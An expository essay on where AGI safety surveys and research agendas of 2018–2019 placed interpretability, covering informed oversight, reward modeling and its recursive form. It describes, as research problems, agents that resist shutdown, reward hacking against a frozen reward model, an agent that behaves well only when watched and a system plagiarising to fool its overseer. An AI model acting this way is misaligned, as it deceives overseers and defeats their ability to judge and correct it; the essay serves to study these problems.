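# Where the AGI safety surveys and research agendas of 2018 and 2019 placed interpretability

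## What did interpretability mean in 2018, and how can we tell whether a document treated it as core?

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that aims to explain how a trained model works, or why it gives the answers it gives. AI safety researchers took an interest in it because the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and an engineer can train, test and sell a neural network without knowing how it arrives at its outputs. Some of these researchers were looking ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built in 2018. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as an AI system that equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The open problems were how to make such a system act as the people it serves intend (alignment), how to find out if it didn't, and how to correct it. Interpretability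 could be a necessary part of making the system safe, or it could be a check on a system made safe by other means.

### Why a trained network is a black box

A small network that reads handwritten digits illustrates the problem. Its input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers. Each of 30 "hidden" units multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 30 hidden values, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output. No programmer chooses the network's 23,860 weights and constants. They start out random, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on 50,000 labelled examples.

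This network is easy to test but hard to understand. At its best, in one ordinary run, it got 9,542 of 10,000 unfamiliar pictures right, while a crude program that goes only by how dark the picture is got 2,225. The network's file contains 23,860 decimals. One of them is, for example, the weight between pixel 400 and hidden unit 17, and a reader can't tell from that number whether it helps the network recognise a 7. A second run from a different random start gives different decimals and a similar score. Someone could do the arithmetic for one picture by hand, in some 23,800 multiplications (about 66 hours at ten seconds each), and would learn the network's answer but not the reason for it.

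Researchers call a model like this a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that their owners keep secret. The digit network is a black box only because of its complexity, since every number in it is open to inspection. The much larger networks that worried AGI safety researchers were also black boxes because of their complexity, so publishing the weights would not have helped the researchers.

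More testing does not fully solve this either, even where a tester can try every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 12,769 possible questions, so one can check them all. The checks establish that the answers are right and leave the method unknown. The researchers recovered the method from the weights:

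1. The network turns each of the two numbers, *a* and *b*, into angles on a circle, using a handful of frequencies *w*.
2. It combines the angles with the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives it the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For each candidate answer *c* it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up these waves over the frequencies, so that they reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

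As a check, they deleted the five frequencies that the network relied on, and its performance fell to chance. Deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly.

That is about as complete an explanation of a neural network as anyone has produced, but it came five years after the main AGI safety surveys and covers a network that only does modular addition. Even for that task, work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Multiplication modulo a prime took longer to explain because analysts kept finding a dense mix of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was a result of the mathematical tool they chose. The usual Fourier transform suits addition. Under the version that suits multiplication, the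 network's embedding becomes sparse, and analysts can see that the network uses discrete logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. So whether people can interpret a network's weights depends partly on the tools they use.

In 2018 interpretability researchers worked more with pictures than with algorithms. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), for example, studies the image classifier GoogLeNet by pairing each neuron with a synthetic image of what that neuron responds to, so that a reader sees something like a floppy ear or a dog's snout instead of an index number. A second technique, attribution, estimates how much each of these detectors pushed the network toward "Labrador retriever". The article acknowledges that tens of thousands of neurons are too many to look at, that a person would need hours to audit the many channels that each affect the output slightly, and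 that grouping neurons to save time loses some information. The label "floppy ear" also loses detail, since GoogLeNet has several such detectors, which seem to differ in droopiness and context.

### One definition and four words

The AGI safety literature took its definition of interpretability from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Starting from a dictionary entry for "interpret", they defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's agenda for training agents on a learned model of what their users want, repeats this definition almost word for word.

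The definition is loose in two ways. It makes interpretability relative to an audience, so the same model can be interpretable to an engineer and opaque to a judge. It also does not require the explanation to match what the model computes. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they focus on ways to test explanations. The most demanding test uses real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. A less demanding test gives ordinary people an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output. The least demanding test uses no people and scores a stand-in for clarity, such as how few variables the model uses.

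They also ask when interpretability is needed, and their answer explains why AGI researchers cared about it. Some systems can do without it, because their mistakes have no significant consequences or because long use has validated them. One example they give is postal code sorting, which is roughly what the digit network does. They say interpretability is needed when there is "incompleteness", meaning that the designers can't write down everything they want from the system, so no test score can show whether they got it. Safety is one of their cases, since nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. Neither exemption would apply to an AGI, because its mistakes could be catastrophic and it would have no track record.

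Authors of the period used three other words alongside interpretability, and they did not keep them apart.

Transparency usually concerns the inside of the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from a trained model without necessarily seeing how it works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction. Lipton divides transparency further by whether a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has a plain meaning, and whether anyone can prove that training will reach a unique solution. The digit network fails all three tests, but Lipton warns against assuming that neural networks are always less transparent than other models, since a compact one may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

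Explainability often means explaining a model's decisions after the fact, frequently by using a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation may match the original's outputs and still misrepresent how the original reached them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs correlate with race, so a fairly accurate imitation could produce the explanation that someone "is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which describes a calculation the original never performs. Rudin would keep the word "interpretable" for models whose form people can follow from the start. That is harder to require of deep networks, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much more difficult even to define in computer vision.

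In the narrow sense that Lipton traces to earlier work, a model is intelligible if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Everitt and colleagues use "intelligibility" far more broadly, for the whole problem of building agents whose decisions we can understand. This is roughly what Leike and colleagues at DeepMind call "interpretability", so a reader who searches Everitt and colleagues' review for that word could wrongly conclude that the subject is missing.

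The confusion over terms continued after 2019. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) briefly defines "interpretable" (some sense of how the technology works), "explainable" (a wider range of users can see why a conclusion was reached) and "transparent" (some access to the data or algorithm), but acknowledges that people use the terms inconsistently. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) complains that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that even its own authors had trouble following the literature.

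### Who was writing, and what their silences can show

The agendas that Everitt and colleagues compare came from a small group of organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical foundations such as decision theory; the Future of Life Institute, whose agenda covered social as well as technical questions; the companies OpenAI and DeepMind; and a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Everitt and colleagues add three institutions whose priorities they inferred from recent publications: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and their own Australian National University. Everitt also co-wrote the DeepMind agenda, which came out six months after the review. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised new work as it appeared.

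An omission means something different in a survey, a research agenda and a newsletter. Everitt and colleagues set out to provide an accessible, up-to-date collection of references. If a collection like that gives a topic little room, the most likely reason is that few relevant papers existed or that the compilers did not know them, so the omission is weak evidence about what they thought important. A research agenda sets out the problems that stand between its authors and a goal, so leaving out a problem that their own proposal plainly raised would be telling. Even so, authors sometimes set a subject aside on purpose. Leike and colleagues leave out the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, while calling such questions obviously important. A newsletter follows publication, so an issue without interpretability papers may only reflect a quiet week, and a long run of issues reflects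 both the supply of papers and the editor's taste. Any opinions the editor gives are better evidence than the number of papers.

### Four measures

A reader can put the same four questions to each of these documents.

1. Heading: does interpretability, under whatever name, have a heading of its own?
2. Space: how much room does it get, compared with the other topics?
3. Reason: what do the authors want it for?
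4. Dependence: if interpretability research failed, would the authors' account of how to build a safe system still stand?

A heading shows that the authors saw a distinct subject, but not that they ranked it highly, because a survey may give a heading to anything with a literature. The space a document gives a topic is easy to measure but is also an unreliable sign of priority, because it depends on the number of available papers, the authors' expertise and how much explaining the topic needs.

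A document's stated reasons for wanting interpretability are better evidence, but the most common one, "trust", needs a closer look. Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, we should trust a sufficiently accurate model even if it isn't interpretable. Trust is therefore a reason for interpretability only where good performance on tests might not carry over to the conditions that matter. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three reasons: confidence about how a model will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity. Someone could want interpretability for all three and still expect safety to come from other work.

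Interpretability is a core direction in a document if the document's own account of a safe system would fail without it, however little space it gets. It has a supporting role if it raises confidence in a system whose safety is supposed to come from something else. For example, one team might propose to train a powerful agent, search its internals for any plan to deceive its overseers, and retrain it if the search finds one. The proposal might describe the search in a single sentence, since nobody knows how to do it, but interpretability is still core because the proposal has no other answer to a deceptive agent. A second team might train its agent on human judgments of its conduct and write ten pages on visualisations that show users what the agent attends to. Interpretability has a supporting role there, because training would produce the same agent without the visualisations.

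Applying the measure takes some judgment, because few authors in 2018 claimed to have a complete plan. Leike and colleagues say that nobody should read their research direction as a plan that achieves alignment when executed. The fair procedure is to take each document's account on its own terms and suppose that everything in it succeeds except interpretability. A literature review has no single account, so the measure has to be applied to each proposal it collects.

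A team may also need interpretability to find out whether an agent is safe, even if it doesn't use interpretability in training. If the team won't release an agent without evidence of its safety, and can get that evidence only by looking inside the agent, interpretability is core. The case for calling it core is much weaker if testing or mathematical proof could provide the same evidence.

Finally, a document may depend on one kind of interpretability and have no use for another. An agent that behaves well only because someone is watching would give good outputs throughout, and a second model that imitated those outputs would give a reassuring explanation. The first team's proposal needs transparency in Lipton's sense, meaning some view of what the agent is computing, and progress on explanations that only match behaviour would not help it.

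## Where did the academic surveys of AGI safety put interpretability?

Everitt and colleagues wrote their May 2018 review for researchers entering AGI safety and for other AI researchers who wanted an overview of the field. It mainly lists problems with AGI and then describes ideas for solving them. Interpretability appears among both the problems and the ideas, under the name "intelligibility".

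### How intelligibility became one of seven clusters

Everitt and colleagues drew up their list of problems by comparing other groups' agendas. Their diagram shows the problems on nine agendas, 48 entries in all, with lines between related ones. In the text, they identify seven clusters of problems that appear in several agendas. They don't describe how they formed the clusters. Each cluster consists of a question or concern and the names other groups gave to the problem or to parts of it.

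| Cluster | Question or concern | Related entries in the agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers make sure that an AGI pursues the goals they intend? | Value specification (MIRI); reward corruption, reward gaming, negative side effects (DeepMind, OpenAI) |
| Reliability | How do we make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals we gave it? | Highly reliable agent design (MIRI); self-modification (DeepMind) |
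| Corrigibility | If we make a mistake in the design, will the agent cooperate while we fix it? | Error-tolerant design (MIRI); safe interruptibility (DeepMind) |
| Security | How do we make an AGI robust to adversaries? | Sandboxing (Berkeley); adversarial inputs (Berkeley, DeepMind) |
| Safe learning | An AGI should avoid fatal mistakes while it learns | Safe exploration, distributional shift (DeepMind, OpenAI); continual learning (Berkeley) |
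| Intelligibility | How can we build agents whose decisions we can understand? | Explainable decisions (Berkeley); informed oversight (MIRI) |
| Societal consequences | An AGI will have legal, economic, political and military effects | Covered only by the Future of Life Institute |

Five problems that had received less attention follow the clusters. One is subagents, which are copies or helpers that an AGI creates and that might keep running after the original is shut down. Another is Paul Christiano's argument that a standard theoretical method of assigning probabilities to hypotheses is "malign", because some hypotheses contain simulated agents with an incentive to influence whoever relies on the method. The other three concern agents that are physically part of the world they act on, agents that exist in many copies, and the paradoxes that can arise when an agent reasons about its own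 computations.

Everitt and colleagues listed intelligibility among the field's recognised problems, but with little support. The intelligibility cluster includes only two of their diagram's 48 entries, and one of those comes from the Berkeley agenda, in which, they write, "the connection to AGI has all but vanished". None of the eight entries in DeepMind's box is about understanding an agent. They say that DeepMind "is also working on these issues" and refer readers to the later section on solutions.

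The review gives every technical cluster its own section, so the heading of that later section adds little evidence of priority beyond the list of clusters.

### Explainable decisions and informed oversight

The two entries that make up the cluster have different purposes, and they need interpretability to different degrees.

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) is an agenda for researchers who build the computer systems that run AI applications. It proposes work on explainable decisions because regulators, and the courts in fields such as healthcare and security, may demand reasons. It calls a result interpretable if an expert can understand it in the concepts of the expert's own field, and a decision explainable if someone can identify which properties of the input were responsible for it and answer what-if questions. Explaining a diagnosis from an X-ray, for example, means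 identifying which features of an organ, such as its size, colour or position, led to the diagnosis, and how slight changes in those features would alter it.

The engineering proposal is to record the computation behind each decision so that people can replay it later. If a video security system raises a false alarm, an engineer could replay the decision with parts of the picture masked to see which part weakens the alarm, or could search past data for similar inputs that led to similar decisions. The engineer can learn what in the video set off the alarm without understanding the network's internals.

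Informed oversight comes from MIRI's machine learning agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how to train a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and error from rewards) to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately. The background is Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which learn to take the actions that a human would rate highly. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, places informed oversight among three topics that aim to increase safety by reducing the system's autonomy.

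An approval-directed agent is only as good as the ratings it receives, and Taylor and colleagues argue that an overseer can be smarter than the agent and still rate it badly, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a system that learns to write novels might copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. Someone with the two books side by side would notice at once, but the overseer doesn't know which book to compare it with.

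jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the LessWrong forum, states the problem more formally. An agent A produces an action *y*. The overseer B cares about its true value *U*(*y*), but can only hand out a reward *B*(*y*). Since A maximises the reward, B gets what it wants only if *B*(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't foresee any systematic error in it. This can fail even when B is the smarter of the two, because A may have had thoughts on the way to *y* that B never has. Say A solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and hands over a few of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions won't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether they belong to a full solution.

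If the overseer, B, could also see the thought processes of the system, A, B would have all the information A had. jessicat lists this as one attempted solution, but notes that it requires B to understand something about how A's mind is built, and would prefer a more general one. Taylor and colleagues are somewhat more favourable. They review methods for visualising neural networks, estimating which inputs mattered to a decision, and building models simple enough to read. They call more transparent systems "a good first step", since the overseer could then evaluate the system's reasons as well as its decisions. They add that no existing work dealt with a system capable of manipulating its supervisors, and that methods which treat the system as a black box may not scale to highly capable systems.

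They also discuss an alternative from Christiano, in which the agent produces a report along with each action. The novelist system would submit its story with a list of the works it had borrowed from, and training would reward it for informative reports even when they lowered the story's rating. Nobody knew what form the reports should take to expose unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour.

The two entries differ greatly in how much their accounts of a safe system depend on interpretability research succeeding. In the Berkeley agenda, explanations help users, lawyers and engineers with decisions that a system has already made. In MIRI's agenda, the overseer's judgment is the training signal, so a highly capable approval-directed agent fails if the overseer can't be informed. Interpretability is necessary there unless reports, or something else, can inform the overseer.

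Readers of the review would not learn this, because Everitt and colleagues name informed oversight without explaining it. They do describe approval-directed agents, but in the section on value specification. That section also covers two other ways of helping an overseer judge well: chaining agents in a hierarchy under a human, and having two systems debate in front of a human. None of these passages mentions intelligibility.

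### One paragraph on solutions

The section on intelligibility is a single paragraph of 136 words, including citations. The section on value specification has about 2,030 words, which reflects how much had been written on reward learning and its failures. The sections on security and safe learning are also short, at about 120 and 180 words.

Everitt and colleagues also published a shorter version at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. They cut the discussion of value specification to about 1,400 words, leaving out the passages on morality and brain-inspired designs. They also dropped meta-cognition from the less studied problems and removed a section on miscellaneous ideas, such as confining an AGI to a "box". They kept the intelligibility paragraph unchanged. They evidently didn't consider it expendable, although it also contained very little to cut.

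The paragraph opens with the concession that understanding what a deep network has learned is "infamously hard", and then reports some recent progress. Two of the works it cites study agents that learn from rewards, the kind of system Everitt and colleagues considered the most promising route to AGI.

The first is a simulated psychology laboratory from DeepMind. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) explain in *Psychlab* that a high score in a rich 3D game does not show which abilities an agent has, because such games draw on several abilities at once and allow several strategies. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and use controlled experiments to isolate one faculty at a time. Leibo and colleagues therefore built a testing room inside one of DeepMind's game worlds. The agent stands in front of a large simulated monitor and starts each trial by looking at a red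 cross. A stimulus then appears, and the agent answers by looking at its choice of target. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct trial and nothing otherwise. People can take the same tests by steering their gaze with a mouse.

One test measures sharpness of vision by having the agent report which way the gap in a ring faces. The software mixes trials at the current difficulty level with trials one level harder and trials drawn from the levels reached so far. The level goes up if the agent gets at least 75% of the harder trials right, and down if it gets fewer than half of the trials at the current level right. The result is a threshold, such as the smallest ring the agent can read, which an engineer can compare directly with what a job requires.

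Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, one of the strongest agents of the time. Its vision was less sharp than a human's even at the same screen resolution, and it learned faster about large targets than small ones. Human vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze, so they added a simple model of this to the agent. The agent then performed better in the laboratory and in laser tag games that they had not designed for the purpose.

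*Psychlab* acknowledges a limit to its comparison with humans. UNREAL doesn't understand language, so the researchers had to teach it each task through rewards, much as researchers do with monkeys, and such long training may change what a test measures. The more important limit for AGI safety is that *Psychlab* measures behaviour, so an agent that behaved well only during tests would pass. In Lipton's terms it is post-hoc, because it shows what an agent can and can't do but not how the agent does it.

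Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did look inside. They studied DQN, a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games from the screen by estimating how much future reward each possible action would bring. Its last hidden layer turns whatever is on the screen into 512 numbers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a DQN on a game.
2. Let it play, and for every game state record the 512 numbers, the picture on the screen, and how sensitive the network's estimates are to each pixel. They did this for 120,000 states.
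3. Compress the 512 numbers to 50 with a standard statistical method, then apply t-SNE, an algorithm that draws a map on which states with similar numbers lie close together.
4. Colour the map by features such as the network's estimate of future reward, the player's position or the number of lives left. Clicking on a point brings up its screen, with the most influential pixels highlighted.
5. Study the clusters and work out by hand what the states in each have in common.

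Similar screens can require opposite actions, and a map of the network's activations can show whether it has learned to treat them differently. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has rescued a diver. Surfacing refills the air supply if a diver is on board, but otherwise the player loses a life.

Zahavy and colleagues found that DQN organises game states into a hierarchy. Some clusters of states have clear entry and exit points, and the researchers interpreted these clusters as skills the network had learned. They concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game without being trained to, and they described its strategy in three games. They also automated part of this analysis with an algorithm that groups states partly by which ones follow each other in play and treats each move between groups as a skill.

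This comes closer to transparency than *Psychlab* does, but it explains how the network sorts situations, not how its weights do the sorting. A person also has to interpret the clusters. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) adds that each map normally covers a single agent, so it isn't obvious how to compare two agents, or even two training runs of the same one.

Everitt and colleagues recommend a "beautiful" 2017 article by Chris Olah and others on visualising the features that image classifiers detect, the line of work that led to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They then cite three papers on text and speech networks without reporting their findings. It was unsettled whether the visualisation methods would carry over to game-playing agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* synthesised images for the output units of agents playing Seaquest. The image for one agent, Rainbow, seemed to show the submarine's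 location and the seabed, but the paper found nothing similarly readable for DQN.

### Missing reasons, and verification under another heading

The only benefit of this work described in the paragraph is an improvement to UNREAL that made the agent better at its tasks. Zahavy and colleagues likewise present their tools as a way to interpret, debug and optimise networks. The paragraph contains no argument that understanding an agent would make it safer.

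Everitt and colleagues make a stronger case for their other topics than for intelligibility, which they introduce by describing how hard the work is. They illustrate value specification with a boat-racing agent that went in circles and crashed into things because its reward function was subtly wrong. They introduce corrigibility with the worry that agents may resist being shut down. For safe learning, they start with an agent that makes about a million catastrophic mistakes in training, then imagine an AGI that sets off the world's nuclear weapons out of curiosity.

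The nearest thing to a reason comes much earlier in the review, which observes that people with the complete blueprint of an AGI might still struggle to understand and predict its behaviour. It also warns that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of yet. That warning could have supported a case for looking inside agents, similar to Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about goals that designers can't fully write down, but the review uses it to justify studying the more esoteric problems.

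They assign other methods some of the work that interpretability might do. Under corrigibility, they discuss detecting misbehaviour early and cite a proposal to monitor an agent's conduct on simulated ethics tests. Under value specification, they mention an argument for modelling AGI designs on the human brain, which is that people already know a lot about human drives and could anticipate the dangers. This argument also relies on understanding the system, though they don't connect it with intelligibility.

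In their review, Everitt and colleagues put formal verification under security. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network satisfies some property on every input the proof covers. They call Reluplex, an algorithm by Guy Katz and others, a "recent breakthrough". It adapts a classic optimisation method to networks built from rectified linear units (units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise), and Katz's team used it to verify networks with 300 such units in eight layers. Security is a sensible place for verification if the aim is to rule out adversarial examples, the tiny changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. But Everitt and colleagues also say the algorithm gives "insight" into how the networks behave in certain important regions, which is close to the purpose of intelligibility research. Taylor and colleagues had instead listed a method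 for verifying simplified versions of neural networks among their examples of transparency research.

Everitt and colleagues never say whether any proposal for a safe AGI depends on intelligibility. Judging by the review's descriptions, three of the proposals they collect don't require anyone to understand the agent's internals: learning a reward function from human choices, making an agent indifferent to shutdown, and keeping it uncertain about its reward so that it defers to people. Approval-directed agents may be an exception, for the reasons MIRI gave.

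### Two other surveys

Sixteen months before the review, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) had given interpretability a more definite place. Richard Mallah compiled this map of the field as input for a conference. It divides research into foundations, verification, validation, security and control. "Interpretability of Blackboxes" appears under control, as one of seven topics in the monitoring part of oversight. Oversight is meant to let operators watch and direct an advanced agent and to give them the knowledge they need to do so. The discussion of monitoring takes up less than two of the document's 36 pages of main text.

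Mallah's black-box topic covers methods that explain a model from outside, such as varying the inputs to see how a decision changes, reporting which inputs counted most, or fitting a simple model to the decisions near a given case. Mallah files pictures of what neural networks have learned under a neighbouring topic, the transparency of "whiteboxes". Other monitoring topics cover detailed logs that work like an aircraft's flight recorder, and how much to report to a human without overwhelming them. Mallah also warns that someone who can see a system's objective may be able to game it, and that a system that has to produce interpretable reports may make less accurate decisions.

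Mallah comes closer than Everitt and colleagues to saying that something depends on interpretability. Mallah writes that aligning a system's values with people's may require informed oversight to scale, and that transparent reinforcement learners "may help a lot with this core control problem". Both claims are tentative, and the core problem is oversight, which transparency would help with. The 2018 review has no equivalent. Its diagram represents the Future of Life Institute by an earlier, broader statement of research priorities, divided into validity, control, verification and security, so its intelligibility cluster has no link to the institute.

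*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, surveys the properties of AI systems instead of the research on them. They thought the field had concentrated on a few kinds of system, citing Everitt's review as one example. They wanted to show developers which design choices affect safety.

The first list in the survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues covers characteristics that researchers already knew, or strongly suspected, to matter, and its first entry is "goal and behaviour scrutability and interpretability". This entry covers whether people can identify and explain a system's goals and subgoals, predict its behaviour, and interpret its internal states. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a system that nobody can interpret may score higher or take less time to develop, but with greater safety risk.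 Developers can shift the balance by keeping components separate, limiting what the system may explore, restricting it to concepts that humans understand, or adding explanation tools.

The entry's place at the top of the list proves little, because the list is unranked, and the entry cites no studies. Still, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a reason, which the 2018 review doesn't. They also treat interpretability as something a developer decides on at the design stage, whereas Everitt and his co-authors mostly report attempts to understand networks after training. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose no method for building a safe AGI, so the test of dependence can't be applied. The scrutability of goals comes up again under motivation in their second, more exploratory list. Supervision is a separate item in that list, and they call it crucial for safety. They classify it by how complete,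 frequent, adaptive and prompt the feedback is, and by whether it covers the whole process or only the result. They do not ask whether the supervisor can tell why the system acted as it did, which was the question behind informed oversight.

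## Did the 2018 reward modeling agenda need interpretability to train an aligned agent?

The DeepMind agenda builds on the idea of learning a reward function from human choices, one of the proposals Everitt and colleagues collected in their review. That proposal didn't require anyone to understand the agent's internals. Leike and colleagues mention interpretability at several points in their account of training as something that might help, but no step of the training depends on it.

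### Learning what the user wants

An agent that plays Atari games can learn by trial and error from the game's score. Answering emails or running a business has no score, because the objective exists only in the user's intentions, and the stand-ins that researchers use can fail badly. Machine translation has BLEU, for example, which measures overlap with human translations, and a system that maximises it directly produces degenerate results. Leike and colleagues propose reward modeling instead:

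1. The agent acts, and the user gives feedback on the results, for instance by picking the better of two attempts.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from this feedback to score behaviour as the user would.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.
4. All of this goes on at once, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a way to score well without doing what the user wanted.

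The user teaches the reward model what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to do it. The user doesn't have to know how to do the task or rate every action, which would be infeasible because an agent can need weeks of play to learn one Atari game.

The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visible difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since someone who can't answer one usually can't tell whether "yes" is right either. Leike and colleagues reply that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking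 an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Such an explanation is an argument for the answer, and it can be sound whether or not it describes how the network reached that answer.

They count the alignment problem as solved when the agent's behaviour accords with the user's intentions. By that definition, two agents that would act alike in every situation are equally aligned, whatever goes on inside them. They also argue that a suitable reward function exists. Call the record of an agent's actions and observations a history, *h*, and let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants: it lets people switch it off, avoids needless side effects and doesn't cheat when nobody is watching. If *H* contains anything at all, this function will do:

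*r*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is in *H*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises *r* perfectly never leaves *H*. As Leike and colleagues recognise, this proves very little about whether reward modeling works in practice. A network might be unable to represent *r*, or to learn it from a practical amount of feedback, and a real agent might not come close to maximising it.

### Agents that help to judge agents

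Some outcomes are too hard for an unaided user to judge. The agenda's examples include machine code, a corporate network, a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear, and the internal activations of a neural network. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for such cases. The user first trains an agent, *A*₁, by ordinary reward modeling on a task that people can judge. *A*₁ then helps the user judge *A*₂, which is learning a harder task, and in general *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user judge *A*ₖ. The recursion works only if the helper's task is simpler and narrower than the next agent's.

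One example in the agenda is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating a single attempt would mean reading the whole book, and training takes many attempts. So the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can judge whether an assistant does them well. When the agent submits a book, the user rates it with the help of the assistants' reports. The ratings train the reward model, which in turn trains the agent. The assistants report only on the book, and nobody needs to know what went on inside the network that wrote it.

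Leike later co-wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which names recursive reward modeling as the company's main direction and describes working versions of it. The assistants in these versions also worked on texts. OpenAI trained a model to summarise books, and it also wrote chapter summaries so that people who hadn't read a book could judge the summary of the whole. Another model criticised its own answers, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

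Leike and colleagues discuss two ways the scheme can go wrong. First, the user might leave out a part when breaking the judgment down, and the new agent might do anything at all with an aspect nobody assesses. They suggest having one agent propose the breakdown and another look for gaps. Second, small mistakes by *A*ₖ₋₁ might lead to larger ones in *A*ₖ. If the errors stay bounded, they say, one can argue that the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction, because *A*₁ is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce the next.

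They also compare the scheme to logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behaviour *x* and the user checks whether it is good, which resembles finding an *x* that makes a formula φ(*x*) true. One level of recursion resembles ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), where *A*₂ proposes *x* and *A*₁ responds with assistance *y*. Each further level adds another quantifier, and mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of them. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. This is only an analogy, since φ stands for a user who always judges correctly, but it shows how little the scheme requires users to know about the agents, which enter the formula only through the behaviour they propose.

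### Ten approaches to five problems

Leike and colleagues expect five challenges as reward modeling scales up:

1. The user may not be able to afford enough feedback.
2. The reward model may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data.
3. The agent may exploit loopholes in the reward model, which they call reward hacking.
4. Some outcomes are so costly that the agent must never cause them, even while learning.
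5. The agent may fail to learn what a correct reward model rewards (the "reward-result gap").

A chart matches these challenges with ten approaches.

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Correcting the reward model while the agent trains | 1, 2, 3 |
| Off-policy feedback | Rating situations the agent hasn't reached | 3, 4 |
| Leveraging existing data | Learning intentions from films and books | 1 |
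| Hierarchical feedback | Rating both fine details and the overall result | 1 |
| Natural language | Giving instructions and feedback in words | 1, 2 |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Letting the agent foresee outcomes by planning | 3, 4 |
| Side-constraints | Blocking actions outright | 3, 4 |
| Adversarial training | Searching for failures and training on them | 3, 4, 5 |
| Uncertainty estimates | Asking the user, or playing safe, when unsure | 1, 2, 5 |
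| Inductive bias | Building in a tendency to generalise well | 1, 2, 5 |

Interpretability is not one of the ten approaches in the chart. Its absence is most surprising for reward hacking, because someone who could read the reward model might find its loopholes before the agent did. Leike and colleagues call one form of reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In an Atari experiment they describe, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game fell sharply. The chart's remedies for reward hacking use more or better-chosen feedback, planning, or blocked actions. In adversarial training, for example, other agents search for weaknesses in the reward model and the user reviews what they find, without anyone needing to understand why the reward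 model made the mistake.

### Five remarks about interpretability

Leike and colleagues also mention interpretability in their account of the recursive part of training. Their list of ways an assistant might help includes "interpreting agent *A*ₖ's internals", along with providing information, summarising large amounts of data and solving sub-problems. Neither of their worked examples uses interpretability.

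Training an assistant to interpret the agent's network would also be unusually hard. Checking a novel's spelling is plainly simpler than writing the novel, but explaining the network that wrote it may not be. The agenda lists a network's activations among the things people can't judge unaided, so the user would probably need further assistants just to tell whether this one was any good. Leike and colleagues don't discuss this.

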